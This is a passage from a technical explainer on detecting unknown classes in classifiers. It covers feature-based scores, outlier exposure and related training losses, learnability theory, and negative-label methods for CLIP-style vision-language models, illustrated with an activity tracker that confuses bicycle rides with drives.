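The constant scales the imaginary logit so that its average over the training data matches that of the top real logit. ViM ranks inputs in the same order as $cr$ minus the energy score, so an input looks unknown if its features are unusual, its logits are low, or both. If $cr$ is 2, the logits (5, 1, 0) give the imaginary class a probability of 5%, and (1, −3, −4) give it 73%. If $cr$ rises to 8, even (5, 1, 0) give it 95%.

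### When the needed feature is missing

Suppose a bicycle ride differs from a drive only in its pedalling. What a score can do then depends on where in the network the information about pedalling disappears:

| Information about pedalling | MSP, MaxLogit, energy, OpenMax | Mahalanobis, nearest neighbour, ViM |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the logits | Can help | Can help |
| Reaches the features but not the logits | Cannot help | Can help |
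| Disappears before the last hidden layer | Cannot help | Cannot help |

If two inputs produce the same logits, any score computed from those logits alone is the same for both, however elaborate the formula. The same is true of features.

ViM and the distance scores are worth the extra work in the case described in the middle row. Pedalling barely varies across walks and drives, so it lies almost entirely outside the directions that ViM treats as normal, and even a weak trace of it could stand out. If the tracker's last hidden layer has no trace of pedalling, detecting it requires a score computed from the raw sensor readings or from another network, or a different set of training labels.

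A trace may not help, because it may be too faint to matter among thousands of other features. In the earlier experiment where a network had learned to tell cats from airplanes and trucks, a distance score detected dogs barely better than guessing.

### Does a better classifier detect unknown classes better?

Vaze and colleagues found that networks that classified their known classes more accurately also tended to be better at detecting unknown ones. They trained three open-set methods on small image datasets, each time keeping some classes out of training. The correlation between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for detecting the unknown ones was 0.95.

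They then tested networks of many designs, all trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. The unknown images came from a larger version of ImageNet, which arranges its classes in a tree. They chose a thousand "hard" classes close to the known ones in the tree and a thousand "easy" ones further away. The correlation was 0.88 for the hard classes and 0.63 for the easy ones. Within the ResNet family of networks, it was at least 0.99 for both.

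Vaze and colleagues also tested whether improving a classifier improves detection, which correlation alone could not show. They trained an ordinary classifier for longer, with more varied images and softened labels, and kept MSP as the score. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, AUROC rose from the previously published 57.7% to 82.7%. Across six benchmarks, better training added about 14 percentage points on average, while switching from MSP to MaxLogit added less than two. ARPL+CS, a more complex method that learns what each class does not look like, scored almost the same as MaxLogit when both had the improved training.

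Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. Training with cross-entropy on unlimited data produces well-calibrated probabilities, so they expect a more accurate network to more reliably give low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. But calibration on known classes doesn't ensure low confidence on an unknown class such as bicycle rides. A more likely reason is that separating the known classes better requires more features, some of which also distinguish unknown ones.

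If so, the benefit should run out when the known classes are easy to separate. A tracker can reach 99% accuracy on walks and drives from speed alone, and it can improve to 99.9% without learning anything about pedalling. Networks with almost the same accuracy can also have very different detection rates, as Hein and colleagues' two house-number classifiers did.

Even an accurate classifier can make many errors in detecting unknown classes. The MaxLogit scores of a bird-species classifier with 86.2% accuracy had an AUROC of 88.3% on the easiest unknown species but 79.3% on harder ones. On ImageNet, AUROC was five to six points lower for hard unknown classes than for easy ones, but it fell by only about 0.6 points when the number of randomly chosen unknown classes rose from 1,000 to 10,000. The openness formula of Scheirer and colleagues counts classes but ignores how similar they are, so it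 doesn't account for most of the difficulty in these tests.

#### The objection from biometrics

Researchers who identify people by face or gait are less willing to rely on closed-set accuracy. Su, Kim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Set Biometrics* that the usual training losses do not match how an open-set system operates. In a closed-set test, a photograph only has to match the right person better than anyone else in the gallery, whereas an open-set test also requires the match to exceed a threshold that depends on how well strangers match their closest lookalikes.

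Suppose an enrolled person's photograph has a similarity of 0.60 with the right gallery entry and at most 0.50 with any other. A closed-set test counts that as a success. But if strangers often reach 0.65 with someone in the gallery, the threshold has to be above 0.65 to reject them, and the system misses the enrolled person. NIST, the US standards institute, compares face identification algorithms by fixing the rate of false matches and reporting how often each algorithm misses an enrolled person.

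Su and colleagues split each training batch into a small gallery of enrolled people and a set of test photographs, some of people outside the gallery, and penalised high scores for these strangers. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) uses such a loss in a system that combines face, body shape and gait. The loss penalises three errors: an enrolled person's score below the threshold, a correct match ranked too low, and a very high score for a stranger.

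Su and colleagues found that this training improved open-set performance on several biometric tasks and also helped closed-set performance. Their results fit the correlation Vaze and colleagues found between the two, but contradict the stronger suggestion that a good closed-set classifier is enough. The measures also differ. AUROC averages over every threshold, whereas a border gate or a police search uses one strict threshold, at which a few lookalikes can decide the result.

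### How the scores compare now

Recent comparisons do not support a single ranking. In 2026 Moharrer, Cifani and colleagues, in *Subject-Level Unknown-Identity Identification from Leap Motion Controller 2 Hand Landmarks*, tried to recognise 21 people from the geometry of their hands, leaving out one person at a time as the unknown:

| Classifier | Detection score | Accuracy on known people | AUROC |
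|---|---|---|---|
| Extra Trees (200 decision trees) | Largest class probability | 99.5% | 95.7% |
| Small neural network | Similarity to the nearest class average | 94.8% | 81.0% |
| Small neural network | OpenMax | 95.1% | 80.7% |

The simplest score ranked first, but it was used with a different classifier, so the table does not show that it is the best score. The fair comparison is between the two neural networks, which have the same design. There, OpenMax's fitted curves made no statistically significant difference compared with a plain similarity score.

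Extra Trees' lead fits the link between accuracy and detection, but it may be partly an artefact. From Moharrer and colleagues' description of the test, the known samples appear to include some used in training. Decision trees can nearly memorise their training data, which would make known people unusually easy to tell from unknown ones.

Extreme value theory has partly returned to use on ImageNet-scale problems. *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement* (Cruz et al., 2024) divides the logits by the size of the features, then fits an extreme-value distribution to turn the result into a probability. The paper reports significant improvements in AUROC and FPR95 with several large networks. These results don't fit easily with the explanation that unknown inputs have smaller features. If they always did, dividing by feature size would remove a useful signal, so the pattern probably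 varies from one network to another.

A probe trained on the same features often outperforms every score by more than the scores differ from one another, as in the ImageNet experiment by Long and colleagues. A designer who has no examples of the unknown classes to train a probe on can reasonably start with MaxLogit, which needs no extra computation, and add a feature-based score if the known classes are few or easy to separate.

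Any score the designer chooses still needs a threshold, and AUROC doesn't help set one. To set theirs, Moharrer and colleagues temporarily removed a second person from the known group and used that person as a practice unknown, which works if later unknown people resemble the practice one. With the resulting threshold, Extra Trees rejected 85% of samples from the real unknown person and wrongly rejected 8% of samples from known people.

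Face recognition researchers have criticised fixed thresholds for years. In *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*, Günther, Cruz and colleagues (2017) called it a "widespread misconception" that thresholding ordinary similarity scores solves the open-set problem, and got better results by thresholding probabilities from an extreme-value model. According to *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025), merging several photographs of each enrolled person into one score can raise closed-set accuracy without removing the weaknesses of a threshold. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) reports that the best threshold varies with the matching software, the conditions of use and the people being matched, so operators have to work it out again for each deployment.

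## Can training prepare a classifier for classes it has never seen?

A detection score cannot use information that the network has discarded. Retraining the network on examples from outside its label set can make it keep more of that information, which also helps detect other unknown classes if the same features distinguish them from the known ones. In experiments, training on a large and varied collection of such examples makes unknown classes much easier to detect when they are very different from the known classes, but often does not help when they are similar.

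### An "other" class

The simplest remedy is to add an extra label. The tracker's maker could record people swimming, rowing and riding trains, label all of it "other", and train a classifier with that as a third class. Object detectors, which locate and name the things in a photograph, commonly have a similar "background" class.

There is no end to the classes a classifier may meet outside those it is taught to recognize, so training can include only a small part of them. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, call the outside classes that appear in training *known unknowns* and all the rest *unknown unknowns*. Common object-detection benchmarks are built so that the training background represents the test background, which makes the "other" class look more dependable than it may be in use.

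The members of the "other" class also have no features in common. A network's final layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of features, so if it labels two inputs "other", it must give the same label to every point between them in feature space. Suppose speed is the only feature that reaches the tracker's final layer. If the tracker labels a swim at 3 km/h and a train ride at 150 km/h "other", it must also label a walk at 5 km/h and a drive at 30 km/h "other". To avoid this, the earlier layers must learn features that group swims with train rides and separate them from walks and drives, even though swims and train rides share only the fact that neither is on the list.

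An "other" class can still help a lot. Dhamija and colleagues trained a network to recognize the ten handwritten digits, with handwritten letters as "other", and tested it on characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. With the threshold set to accept 1% of the Devanagari characters as digits, the network correctly labelled 75% of the actual digits. A network trained without the "other" class correctly labelled only 8%.

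### Training the network to be undecided

A designer can instead leave the label set alone and train the network to give outliers no clear label. The *entropic open-set loss* of Dhamija and colleagues uses ordinary cross-entropy for known inputs. For an outlier $x'$, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x')$$

where $p_k$ is the softmax share of class $k$. This is lowest when all $K$ classes have equal shares. If the tracker gives an outlier 88% for driving and 12% for walking, the loss is about 1.12, while an even split would bring it down to 0.69. Training therefore lowers the driving logit and raises the walking logit until they meet, and a threshold of 80% would then reject the recording. The outlier does not have to resemble other outliers. It only has to stop resembling one known class more than the rest.

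Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used nearly the same loss:

$$E_{\text{known}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda \, E_{\text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x')\right]$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the outliers, and the researchers used 0.5 for images and 1 for text. (If the known classes differ in size, they suggest aiming for each class's own frequency instead of equal shares. For vision-language models, the outliers can be extra class names.) What they added was evidence that a designer could take outliers from a large existing collection, without knowing what the classifier would meet later. They trained ordinary classifiers, continued training for a few more rounds with outliers, and tested both versions on several sets of unknown inputs, using the largest softmax share as the detection score:

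| Known classes | Outliers | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Small images from the web | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Small images from the web | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Small images from the web | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | Other ImageNet classes | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | ImageNet classes | 66.5% | 90.6% |
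| Sentiment of film reviews | Wikipedia sentences | 61.6% | 89.3% |

These gains are far larger than those from switching between detection scores, but they may be somewhat inflated. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every CIFAR image from the web collection but left in other images of the same kinds of object, so the network may have trained on some of its "unknown" classes.

Outlier Exposure also improved a different type of detector, PixelCNN++, which estimates how probable an image is. After training on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, PixelCNN++ usually gave higher probabilities to house numbers than to new pictures of animals and vehicles, with an AUROC of 15.8%. Outlier Exposure raised the AUROC to 75.8%.

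Hendrycks and colleagues found that a classifier with a reject class performed worse than one trained to be undecided about outliers, even with the same kind of training. Dhamija and colleagues found that the advantage of an undecided network over an "other" class depended on the data. On digits and Devanagari, the entropic loss, which trains a network to be undecided about outliers, raised the share of correctly labelled digits from 75% to 96%. They also trained on CIFAR-10 with half of CIFAR-100's groups of classes as outliers, and tested on the other half. When the network accepted 1% of the unknowns, it correctly labelled 35% of known images with the entropic loss, 34% with an "other" class and 23% with neither. On house numbers, the entropic loss did slightly worse than training without outliers, at 43% compared with 46%.

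Their second loss exploits the tendency of unknown inputs to produce smaller features. The *objectosphere loss* adds a penalty based on the length of the feature list $h$:

$$\begin{cases} \max(\xi - \lVert h \rVert, 0)^2 & \text{for known inputs} \\ \lVert h \rVert^2 & \text{for outliers} \end{cases}$$

The loss penalizes known inputs whose features are shorter than $\xi$ and outliers whose features are not zero. Equal softmax shares don't guarantee small features, because large features can also produce equal logits. A network trained with this loss, using softmax shares multiplied by feature length as the score, correctly labelled 43% of known images in the CIFAR-100 test and 55% in the house-number test. The loss adds two settings to tune.

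### Which outliers help

Dhamija and colleagues also swapped the outliers in the digit experiment. Training on letters helped the network reject photographs, but training on photographs did not help it reject letters. Almost any feature separates a digit from a photograph of a truck, so a network can learn to reject trucks without learning much about the detailed shapes of digits, which it needs to reject letters. For the tracker, flights would be poor outliers because speed alone distinguishes them. Electric scooter rides would be better because the network would have to learn features other than speed.

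Outliers do not have to resemble the later unknowns if those unknowns are very different from the known classes. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with natural images as outliers, and it became better at detecting emojis. The variety of outliers mattered more than their number. When they increased the number of CIFAR-100 classes among the outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier from 10 to 30, the area under the precision-recall curve, another summary of detection over all thresholds, rose from 78.5% to 85.1%. It was 85.3% with 50 classes, and adding more barely helped. Using only 50,000 of the 80 million web images made almost no difference.

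When the outliers were known images with added noise, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. Concentrating on the most difficult outliers improved detection of the hardest unknowns but slightly worsened detection of plain noise. A designer therefore needs outliers that are both varied and close to the known classes. Close ones are the hardest to find, because a collection of everything that resembles a drive but isn't one would amount to a list of the missing classes.

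### Making outliers from the known classes

Several methods generate the outliers instead. The early ones used a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), a pair of networks in which one produces artificial images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. G-OpenMax trains OpenMax with the generated images as an extra class. OSRCI starts from a real photograph and searches the generator's possible outputs for a *counterfactual* image, a similar one that the classifier no longer assigns to any known class.

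Hendrycks and colleagues compared training on real outliers with an earlier method that trains a GAN to produce images near the boundaries between known classes. For CIFAR-10, the GAN raised AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, and further training with real outliers raised it to 97.2%. For CIFAR-100, AUROC rose from 67.2% to 69.3% with the GAN, then to 77.9% with real outliers.

*Virtual outlier synthesis* (VOS) generates features instead of images. It fits a bell-shaped distribution to each known class's features and draws artificial points from the sparse outer edge. If the leg sensor's reading varies around zero with a standard deviation of 2 during drives, a virtual outlier might have a reading of 8, and training on such points would teach the tracker to treat any pedalling as unfamiliar. But the method can only vary features that the network already computes. In *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, Zhang,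 Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) add that real classes may not form bell-shaped clouds, especially when there are many, and that other researchers had trouble making VOS work even with CIFAR-100's hundred classes.

Zhang and colleagues' own method blends a known input $x$ with a real outlier $x'$. They pick a random share $m$ between 0 and 1 and compute

$$\tilde{x} = m\,x + (1-m)\,x' \qquad\qquad \tilde{y} = m\,y + (1-m)\,u$$

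Here $y$ gives 100% to the correct class, $u$ gives every class an equal share, and $\tilde{y}$ is the output the network should produce for the blend. (A second version pastes a patch of one image into the other.) If the tracker's maker blends equal parts of a drive at 60 km/h and an exercise-bike session with 80 pedal strokes a minute, the result has a speed of 30 km/h and 40 strokes a minute, similar to a gentle bicycle ride. The target is 75% for driving and 25% for walking. Training on such blends should make confidence fall gradually as an input moves away from the known classes, instead of staying high until it reaches the outliers.

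#### A test on near and far unknowns

To see how much the closeness of the unknowns matters, Zhang and colleagues kept the outliers fixed and changed the test. They built four classifiers, for types of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds, with 90 to 200 known classes each. The near unknowns were types of the same thing left out of training, such as other species of bird. The far unknowns came from the other three datasets. The outliers were web images, from which the researchers had removed 491,000 that related to any of the four subjects. The table gives FPR95, the share of unknown inputs accepted, averaged over three choices of known classes:

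| Known classes | Far: no outliers | Far: Outlier Exposure | Far: blends | Near: no outliers | Near: Outlier Exposure | Near: blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 29% | 1% | 1% | 79% | 80% | 71% |
| Cars | 13% | under 1% | under 1% | 44% | 48% | 31% |
| Butterflies | 12% | 7% | 6% | 67% | 69% | 60% |
| Birds | 31% | 2% | 8% | 78% | 79% | 73% |

Outlier Exposure nearly eliminated errors on far unknowns for three of the four classifiers, but made near unknowns slightly harder to detect for all four. In a map of the networks' features, the web images used as training outliers surrounded the far unknowns. Many near unknowns lay close to the known classes or among them, where there were no outliers to train on, which may explain the difference.

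Blending known images with outliers helped with near unknowns every time and raised accuracy on the known classes by about one percentage point, but the bird classifier still accepted almost three-quarters of the unfamiliar species. Blending known images only with one another helped less with near unknowns and rarely helped with far ones, so the outliers did contribute.

The advantage of blends does not hold everywhere. Fleischmann, Bennette and Inkawhich (2023), in *Establishing baselines and introducing TernaryMixOE for fine-grained out-of-distribution detection*, trained classifiers to identify military ships in satellite images, using everyday photographs as outliers. Both blending methods did worse than plain Outlier Exposure on unknown ships. The researchers suggest that the cause may be the ships' widely varying resolution or the difference in viewpoint between satellite images and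 ground-level photographs, but they did not test either explanation.

#### Recent work

Researchers still use synthetic outliers for signals that, unlike images, can't be collected in bulk from the web. Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition*, identify drones by their radio signals. They use a GAN to generate artificial signals and keep those that the trained classifier gets wrong. They then retrain only the final layer on real and artificial signals and apply OpenMax's fitted curves. With 25 types of drone, they report 95.1% accuracy on known types and 96.1% in the open-set test.

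Those figures are for the whole system, which also trains features in a new way, so they do not show how much the artificial signals contributed. Because the earlier layers stay frozen, training on the artificial signals cannot add features the network lacks. Gao and colleagues themselves note that the original G-OpenMax improved results on monochrome images but not significantly on natural ones. According to Zhao and colleagues, most recent open-set methods have moved away from synthetic unknowns because training with them is complicated and they may not represent real unknowns.

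### When can an algorithm learn to detect unknowns?

These experiments don't show whether a better algorithm could succeed where Outlier Exposure failed. Fang, Li and colleagues used learning theory to study this question in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and extended their results in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

Their definition starts with a *domain* $D$, which consists of a distribution of known inputs, a distribution of unknown inputs, and the share of unknown inputs in use. The algorithm $A$ receives a sample $S$ of $n$ known inputs and no unknown ones. It must choose a classifier from a family $H$, such as all neural networks of a certain size. The risk $R_D$ is the average error on the mixture of known and unknown inputs. Detection is *learnable* for a collection of domains if some algorithm satisfies

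$$E\left[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in H} R_D(h)\right] \leq \epsilon(n)$$

for every domain in the collection, where $\epsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The second term is the lowest error that any classifier in the family can achieve. So the definition does not require perfect detection, only that the algorithm gets as close as desired to the best available classifier, given enough data. For ordinary classification, many families of classifiers meet this standard whatever the distribution.

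#### Why overlap makes it impossible

The algorithm does not know what share of future inputs will be unknown. Call that share $\alpha$. Since the training data are the same for every value of $\alpha$, a single classifier has to be close to the best for all of them, including values near zero, where only errors on known inputs matter, and values near one, where only errors on unknown inputs matter. This is possible only if

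$$\inf_{h} R_D^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,\inf_{h} R_D^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,\inf_{h} R_D^{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $R^{\text{in}}$ and $R^{\text{out}}$ are the average errors on known and unknown inputs. In words, the best classifier for the mixture must be as good on each part as a classifier designed for that part alone. Fang and colleagues call this the *linear condition* and prove that learning is impossible without it.

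Overlap between the known and unknown distributions violates the condition. Suppose a tracker measures only speed, and driving is its only known class. Every bicycle ride is between 10 and 30 km/h, and so is one drive in ten, with the same distribution of speeds. If half of all trips are bicycle rides, the best policy is to reject every trip in that range as unknown, which gives 5% errors. If only 1% are bicycle rides, the best policy is to accept them all as drives, which gives 1% errors, compared with 9.9% for rejecting them. The training data contain only drives and are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can pick the best policy in both, however many drives it is trained on.

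The theorem rules out reaching the lowest possible error in every domain, but it does not rule out doing reasonably well. For example, the tracker's maker could reject everything between 10 and 30 km/h and keep the error rate at or below 10%, whatever the share of bicycle rides. A designer who decides in advance to keep 95% of known inputs also doesn't need to know how common unknown inputs are.

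AUROC does not depend on that share either, but overlap can still make the best AUROC unreachable. Suppose 10% of drives are at exactly 20 km/h and another 10% at exactly 40 km/h, while all bicycle rides are at 20 and all bus rides are at 40. The best ranking for detecting bicycles treats 20 km/h as the least familiar speed and has an AUROC of 95%. The best ranking for buses does the same with 40 km/h. No ranking reaches 95% for both, and one that ties the two speeds as least familiar gets 90% for each. Without examples of either unknown class, the algorithm cannot determine which ranking to use.

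#### What makes learning possible

Even when known and unknown inputs do not overlap, detection may not be learnable. If unknown inputs can lie anywhere outside the known region, they may fill narrow gaps between known inputs, and a family of classifiers with limited complexity cannot fit every possible pattern of gaps. Fang and colleagues prove that, for standard neural networks, detection is learnable across all domains without overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital inputs meet that condition, but a small CIFAR image can take about $10^{7398}$ different values, and a guarantee that depends on covering them has no practical use.

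More useful guarantees need assumptions about the unknowns. One is that every unknown input differs from every possible known input by more than some fixed distance. As the training data grow, they fill in the known region, and a nearest-neighbour detector can reject any input too far from all the training examples. Fang and colleagues show that this method approaches the best possible result if the inputs lie in a bounded, closed region and the known classes are learnable. They take the distance assumption to describe far unknowns, and call a theory of near unknowns an open question.

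Another theorem covers the usual case, where a designer has a limited number of known datasets. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each known distribution, a single classifier is close to the best on both the known inputs and every unknown distribution under consideration. This condition, called *compatibility*, is harder to satisfy when the designer wants to cover more unknown distributions. The paper concludes that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

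Some of the negative results about learnability depend on requiring one rate of learning for all domains. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) studies a weaker, *non-uniform* standard and finds that several of these results become positive. Others remain negative even when known and unknown inputs do not overlap.

#### What one kind of outlier can teach

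Fang and colleagues assume that training includes no outliers, so their theorems do not apply directly to Outlier Exposure, but their reasoning about compatibility still applies. With training examples of one kind of outlier, detecting that kind becomes ordinary classification, which more data can improve. Detection of another kind is not guaranteed unless the same classifier happens to suit both.

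Suppose the tracker's maker uses high-speed train rides as the training outliers. A tracker that is undecided above 200 km/h and confident below it makes no errors on drives or on these train rides. A tracker that is also undecided whenever it detects pedalling does equally well. The training data don't favour the second tracker, and since neither drives nor train rides involve pedalling, weight decay would shrink any weight on that signal. The maker could measure an AUROC of 100% on new train rides and still have a tracker that logs every bicycle ride as a drive.

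Dhamija and colleagues suggest training with half of the outlier classes and testing on the other half to choose the settings of their loss. The same split shows whether a classifier trained to reject train rides and swimming also rejects, say, rowing and skating. Testing on more train rides would not show this. If the classifier does not reject these new activities, its maker has little reason to expect it to reject an activity that nobody thought to record.

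## Do vision-language and language models remove the problem?

Vision-language models learn from so many captioned pictures that they can recognise most everyday classes a tracker's developers might leave out. They still make open-set errors because users give them a finite list of names to choose from. Models that answer in their own words don't need such a list, but their answers are often too vague to use, and a program that has to act on those answers usually needs them to come from a list.

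### The query set is a label set

CLIP has two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. Training brings each image's list close to its caption's list. To classify an image, the user supplies a *query set*, a list of class names. CLIP puts each name into a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" and chooses the class whose phrase has the highest *cosine similarity* to the image. This measure is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

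Cosine similarities from CLIP fall in a narrow range, typically around 0.3 for a picture and a matching text and 0.1 for a mismatch (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*). Designers therefore divide them by a small constant called the *temperature*, often 0.01, before applying softmax.

Suppose the tracker's maker adds a camera and uses CLIP with the query set "walking" and "driving". A picture from the bicycle ride has a similarity of 0.20 with "walking" and 0.22 with "driving". Dividing by 0.01 gives logits of 20 and 22, and softmax gives driving 88%, the same wrong answer as before. If the maker adds "cycling", which has a similarity of 0.30, cycling gets over 99.9%. CLIP can already recognise cycling and only needs the label in its query set, whereas the two-label tracker may never have learned anything about pedalling.

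In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) redefine the closed-set assumption for vision-language models. Under their definition, a model is closed-set if it assumes that the query set includes every class that will appear in use, however broad the training data were.

### Taking away the right answer

Miller and colleagues tested six models: CLIP, ALIGN, CoCa, ImageBind, SigLIP and LanguageBind. They showed each model the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set twice, first with all 1,000 class names in the query set and then with the photograph's own class removed, so every answer in the second test counted as an open-set error. They checked whether a threshold could keep the correct answers from the first test while rejecting the errors from the second.

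At a threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers, 42% to 54% of the accepted answers were open-set errors, even with the best score for each model. These figures leave out confusions between known classes. Reducing the share to 5% required a threshold so strict that no model kept more than about 11% of its correct answers.

The proportion of accepted answers that are open-set errors depends on how many photographs are unknown, and this test used equal numbers of known and unknown ones. The results imply that, at the 95% threshold, CLIP accepted about 69% of unknown photographs and LanguageBind, the best of the six, about 53%. If only one photograph in ten were unknown, open-set errors would make up about 11% of CLIP's accepted answers instead of 54%.

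The test also counts some correct answers as errors, because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports relabelling 31,250 of the same photographs, leaving out mostly wildlife that is hard to identify. Of these, 37.9% had several correct labels, and another 6.1% had a single correct label different from ImageNet's. For about 44% of these photographs, removing ImageNet's label leaves a correct one in the query set. The true number of open-set errors is therefore lower than 50,000, but how much lower depends on how often the models chose a remaining correct label.

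Softmax probabilities separated correct answers from open-set errors better than raw similarities did. For CLIP, AUROC was 79.7% with softmax and 72.2% with cosine similarity. In many ordinary classifiers, by contrast, the largest logit is more useful than the largest softmax probability.

More accurate models also tended to be better at detecting unknown classes, as Vaze and colleagues had found for ordinary classifiers. That pattern did not hold for seven object detectors that Miller and colleagues tested on everyday photographs. ViLD was the best of the seven at finding and naming known objects but the worst at separating correct detections from open-set errors. Six of the detectors already had an entry for "background" or something similar, yet at a threshold that kept 95% of correct detections, they made at least three open-set errors for every correct detection.

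#### Adding random and related words

Miller and colleagues also added meaningless strings such as "braxl" to the query set. If a photograph matched one of these better than any class name, the system rejected it.

| Model | Random words | Open-set errors | Accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | None | 50,000 | 76.8% |
| ImageBind | 500 | 29,172 | 71.7% |
| ImageBind | 2,500 | 22,872 | 68.4% |
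| CLIP | None | 50,000 | 62.1% |
| CLIP | 2,500 | 35,092 | 57.3% |

With 2,500 random words, ImageBind rejected 54% of the unknown photographs and lost correct answers on 8.4% of the known ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common unknown classes are. Among 1,000 photographs of which 100 are unknown, the words would prevent about 54 open-set errors but remove about 76 correct answers.

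The words also helped CLIP less than the error counts suggest, because most of the errors they removed already had low softmax shares and a threshold would have caught them without the words. With ImageBind, the words also removed confident errors.

In another experiment, Miller and colleagues added real classes from WordNet to the query set. Each new class was related to an ImageNet class, but not too closely: the two shared a grandparent in WordNet's tree but not a parent. As the list grew, the models became worse at separating correct answers from open-set errors. They also became less accurate on known classes, because each added name was another wrong label that a photograph of a known class could receive.

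Miller and colleagues conclude that a query set containing every noun may not be a practical solution. But their test always removes the photograph's true class, so an added name could almost never be the right answer. The experiment measures the cost of a longer list without the benefit of sometimes adding the missing class. (Training a classifier on more classes is different, because it can also change the features the network learns.)

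### Using words to represent what is absent

The simplest score for detecting unknown classes with CLIP is *maximum concept matching* (MCM), the largest softmax probability over the known class names. Like any softmax probability, it only measures how well the image matches one known name relative to the others.

Jiang and colleagues' method, NegLabel, adds *negative labels*, words that should match unknown images better than known ones. It chooses them before seeing any images:

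1. Take tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet.
2. Use CLIP's text encoder to measure the distance from each word to every known class name.
3. Rank the words by their distance to a fairly close known name. With ImageNet's 1,000 names, this is roughly the 50th closest, so a few unusual class names cannot rule out a useful word.
4. Keep the 10,000 words with the greatest distances.

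Let $s_i$ be an image's similarity to known name $i$, $\tilde{s}_j$ its similarity to negative label $j$, and $\tau$ the temperature. The detection score is the share of softmax that goes to the known names:

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_i e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{s_i/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\tilde{s}_j/\tau}}$$

Suppose the only negative label is "handlebar", and the picture from the bicycle ride has a similarity of 0.25 to it. The picture's similarity is 0.20 to "walking" and 0.22 to "driving", so its score is about 5%, and almost any threshold would reject it. Its MCM score, at the same temperature, was 88%. A picture from a real drive, with a similarity of 0.30 to "driving" and 0.20 to both "walking" and "handlebar", scores over 99.9% with the negative label included.

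Because the score sums over all the known names, confusion between two of them, such as husky and malamute, does not lower it. NegLabel uses the negative labels only to accept or reject an image, and it labels accepted images from the known names alone. The negative labels therefore cannot give an accepted image a wrong label, but they can make the system reject an image it would have labelled correctly.

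#### Why the choice of words matters

Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit of many negative labels by counting matches. Suppose a known image matches each negative label with probability 1%, and an unknown image with probability 2%. With 100 labels, the expected numbers of matches are 1 and 2, with standard deviations of about 1.0 and 1.4, so the counts overlap heavily. With 10,000 labels, the expected numbers are 100 and 200, with standard deviations of about 10 and 14, so the counts hardly overlap.

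The calculation assumes that matches are independent, but an image that matches "lagoon" will probably match "bay" too. It also assumes that every label matches unknown images more often than known ones. Labels that match known images more often make detection worse. Jiang and colleagues compared chosen words with random ones from WordNet, using ImageNet as the known classes and four other datasets as the unknown ones. The table shows the average FPR95, the share of unknown images accepted, which was 44% for MCM:

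| Number of words | Chosen by NegLabel | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 36% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 25% | 35% |
| 50,000 | 32% | 34% |

The 100 words furthest from ImageNet's classes were almost useless because they were also far from the images of unknown classes. A good negative label has to differ from the known classes but resemble something that might appear in a picture. Beyond the first 10,000 words, the ranked words are closer to the known classes, and images of those classes begin to match them.

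Adding a hundred random words did no better than MCM, but adding a thousand or more reduced errors, so indiscriminate additions can help. The related WordNet classes that Miller and colleagues used were at a disadvantage because they were similar enough to ImageNet's classes that known photographs could match them instead, and because the system treated them as labels rather than as reasons to reject an image. Their unknown images were also harder to detect, since removing one dog breed from the query set leaves many similar breeds.

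Choosing distant words has a cost for unknown classes that resemble known ones. "Cycling" is related to both "walking" and "driving", so NegLabel might leave it out and keep "volcano". Ansari, Wang and Xiong (2025), in *NegRefine*, compared several methods on plant photographs from iNaturalist and on NINCO, a set that its creators designed to contain no ImageNet classes. All the methods used the same version of CLIP:

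| Method | What it adds to the known names | FPR95 on iNaturalist | FPR95 on NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | Nothing | 32.2% | 79.3% |
| CLIPN | A learned "no" version of each name | 19.1% | 66.5% |
| NegLabel | Distant words | 1.9% | 68.7% |
| NegRefine | Filtered words and combined phrases | 1.5% | 62.0% |

NegLabel's result on iNaturalist is unusually good partly because WordNet contains many plant names. *OT-DETECTOR* (2025) points out that the negative labels can even include the true name of what is in the picture. In those cases, NegLabel has effectively added the missing class to the list. The paper also notes that NegLabel's results depend strongly on the wording around each name, and that NegLabel's developers got the best results with "the nice" followed by the class name.

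#### When negative labels match known images

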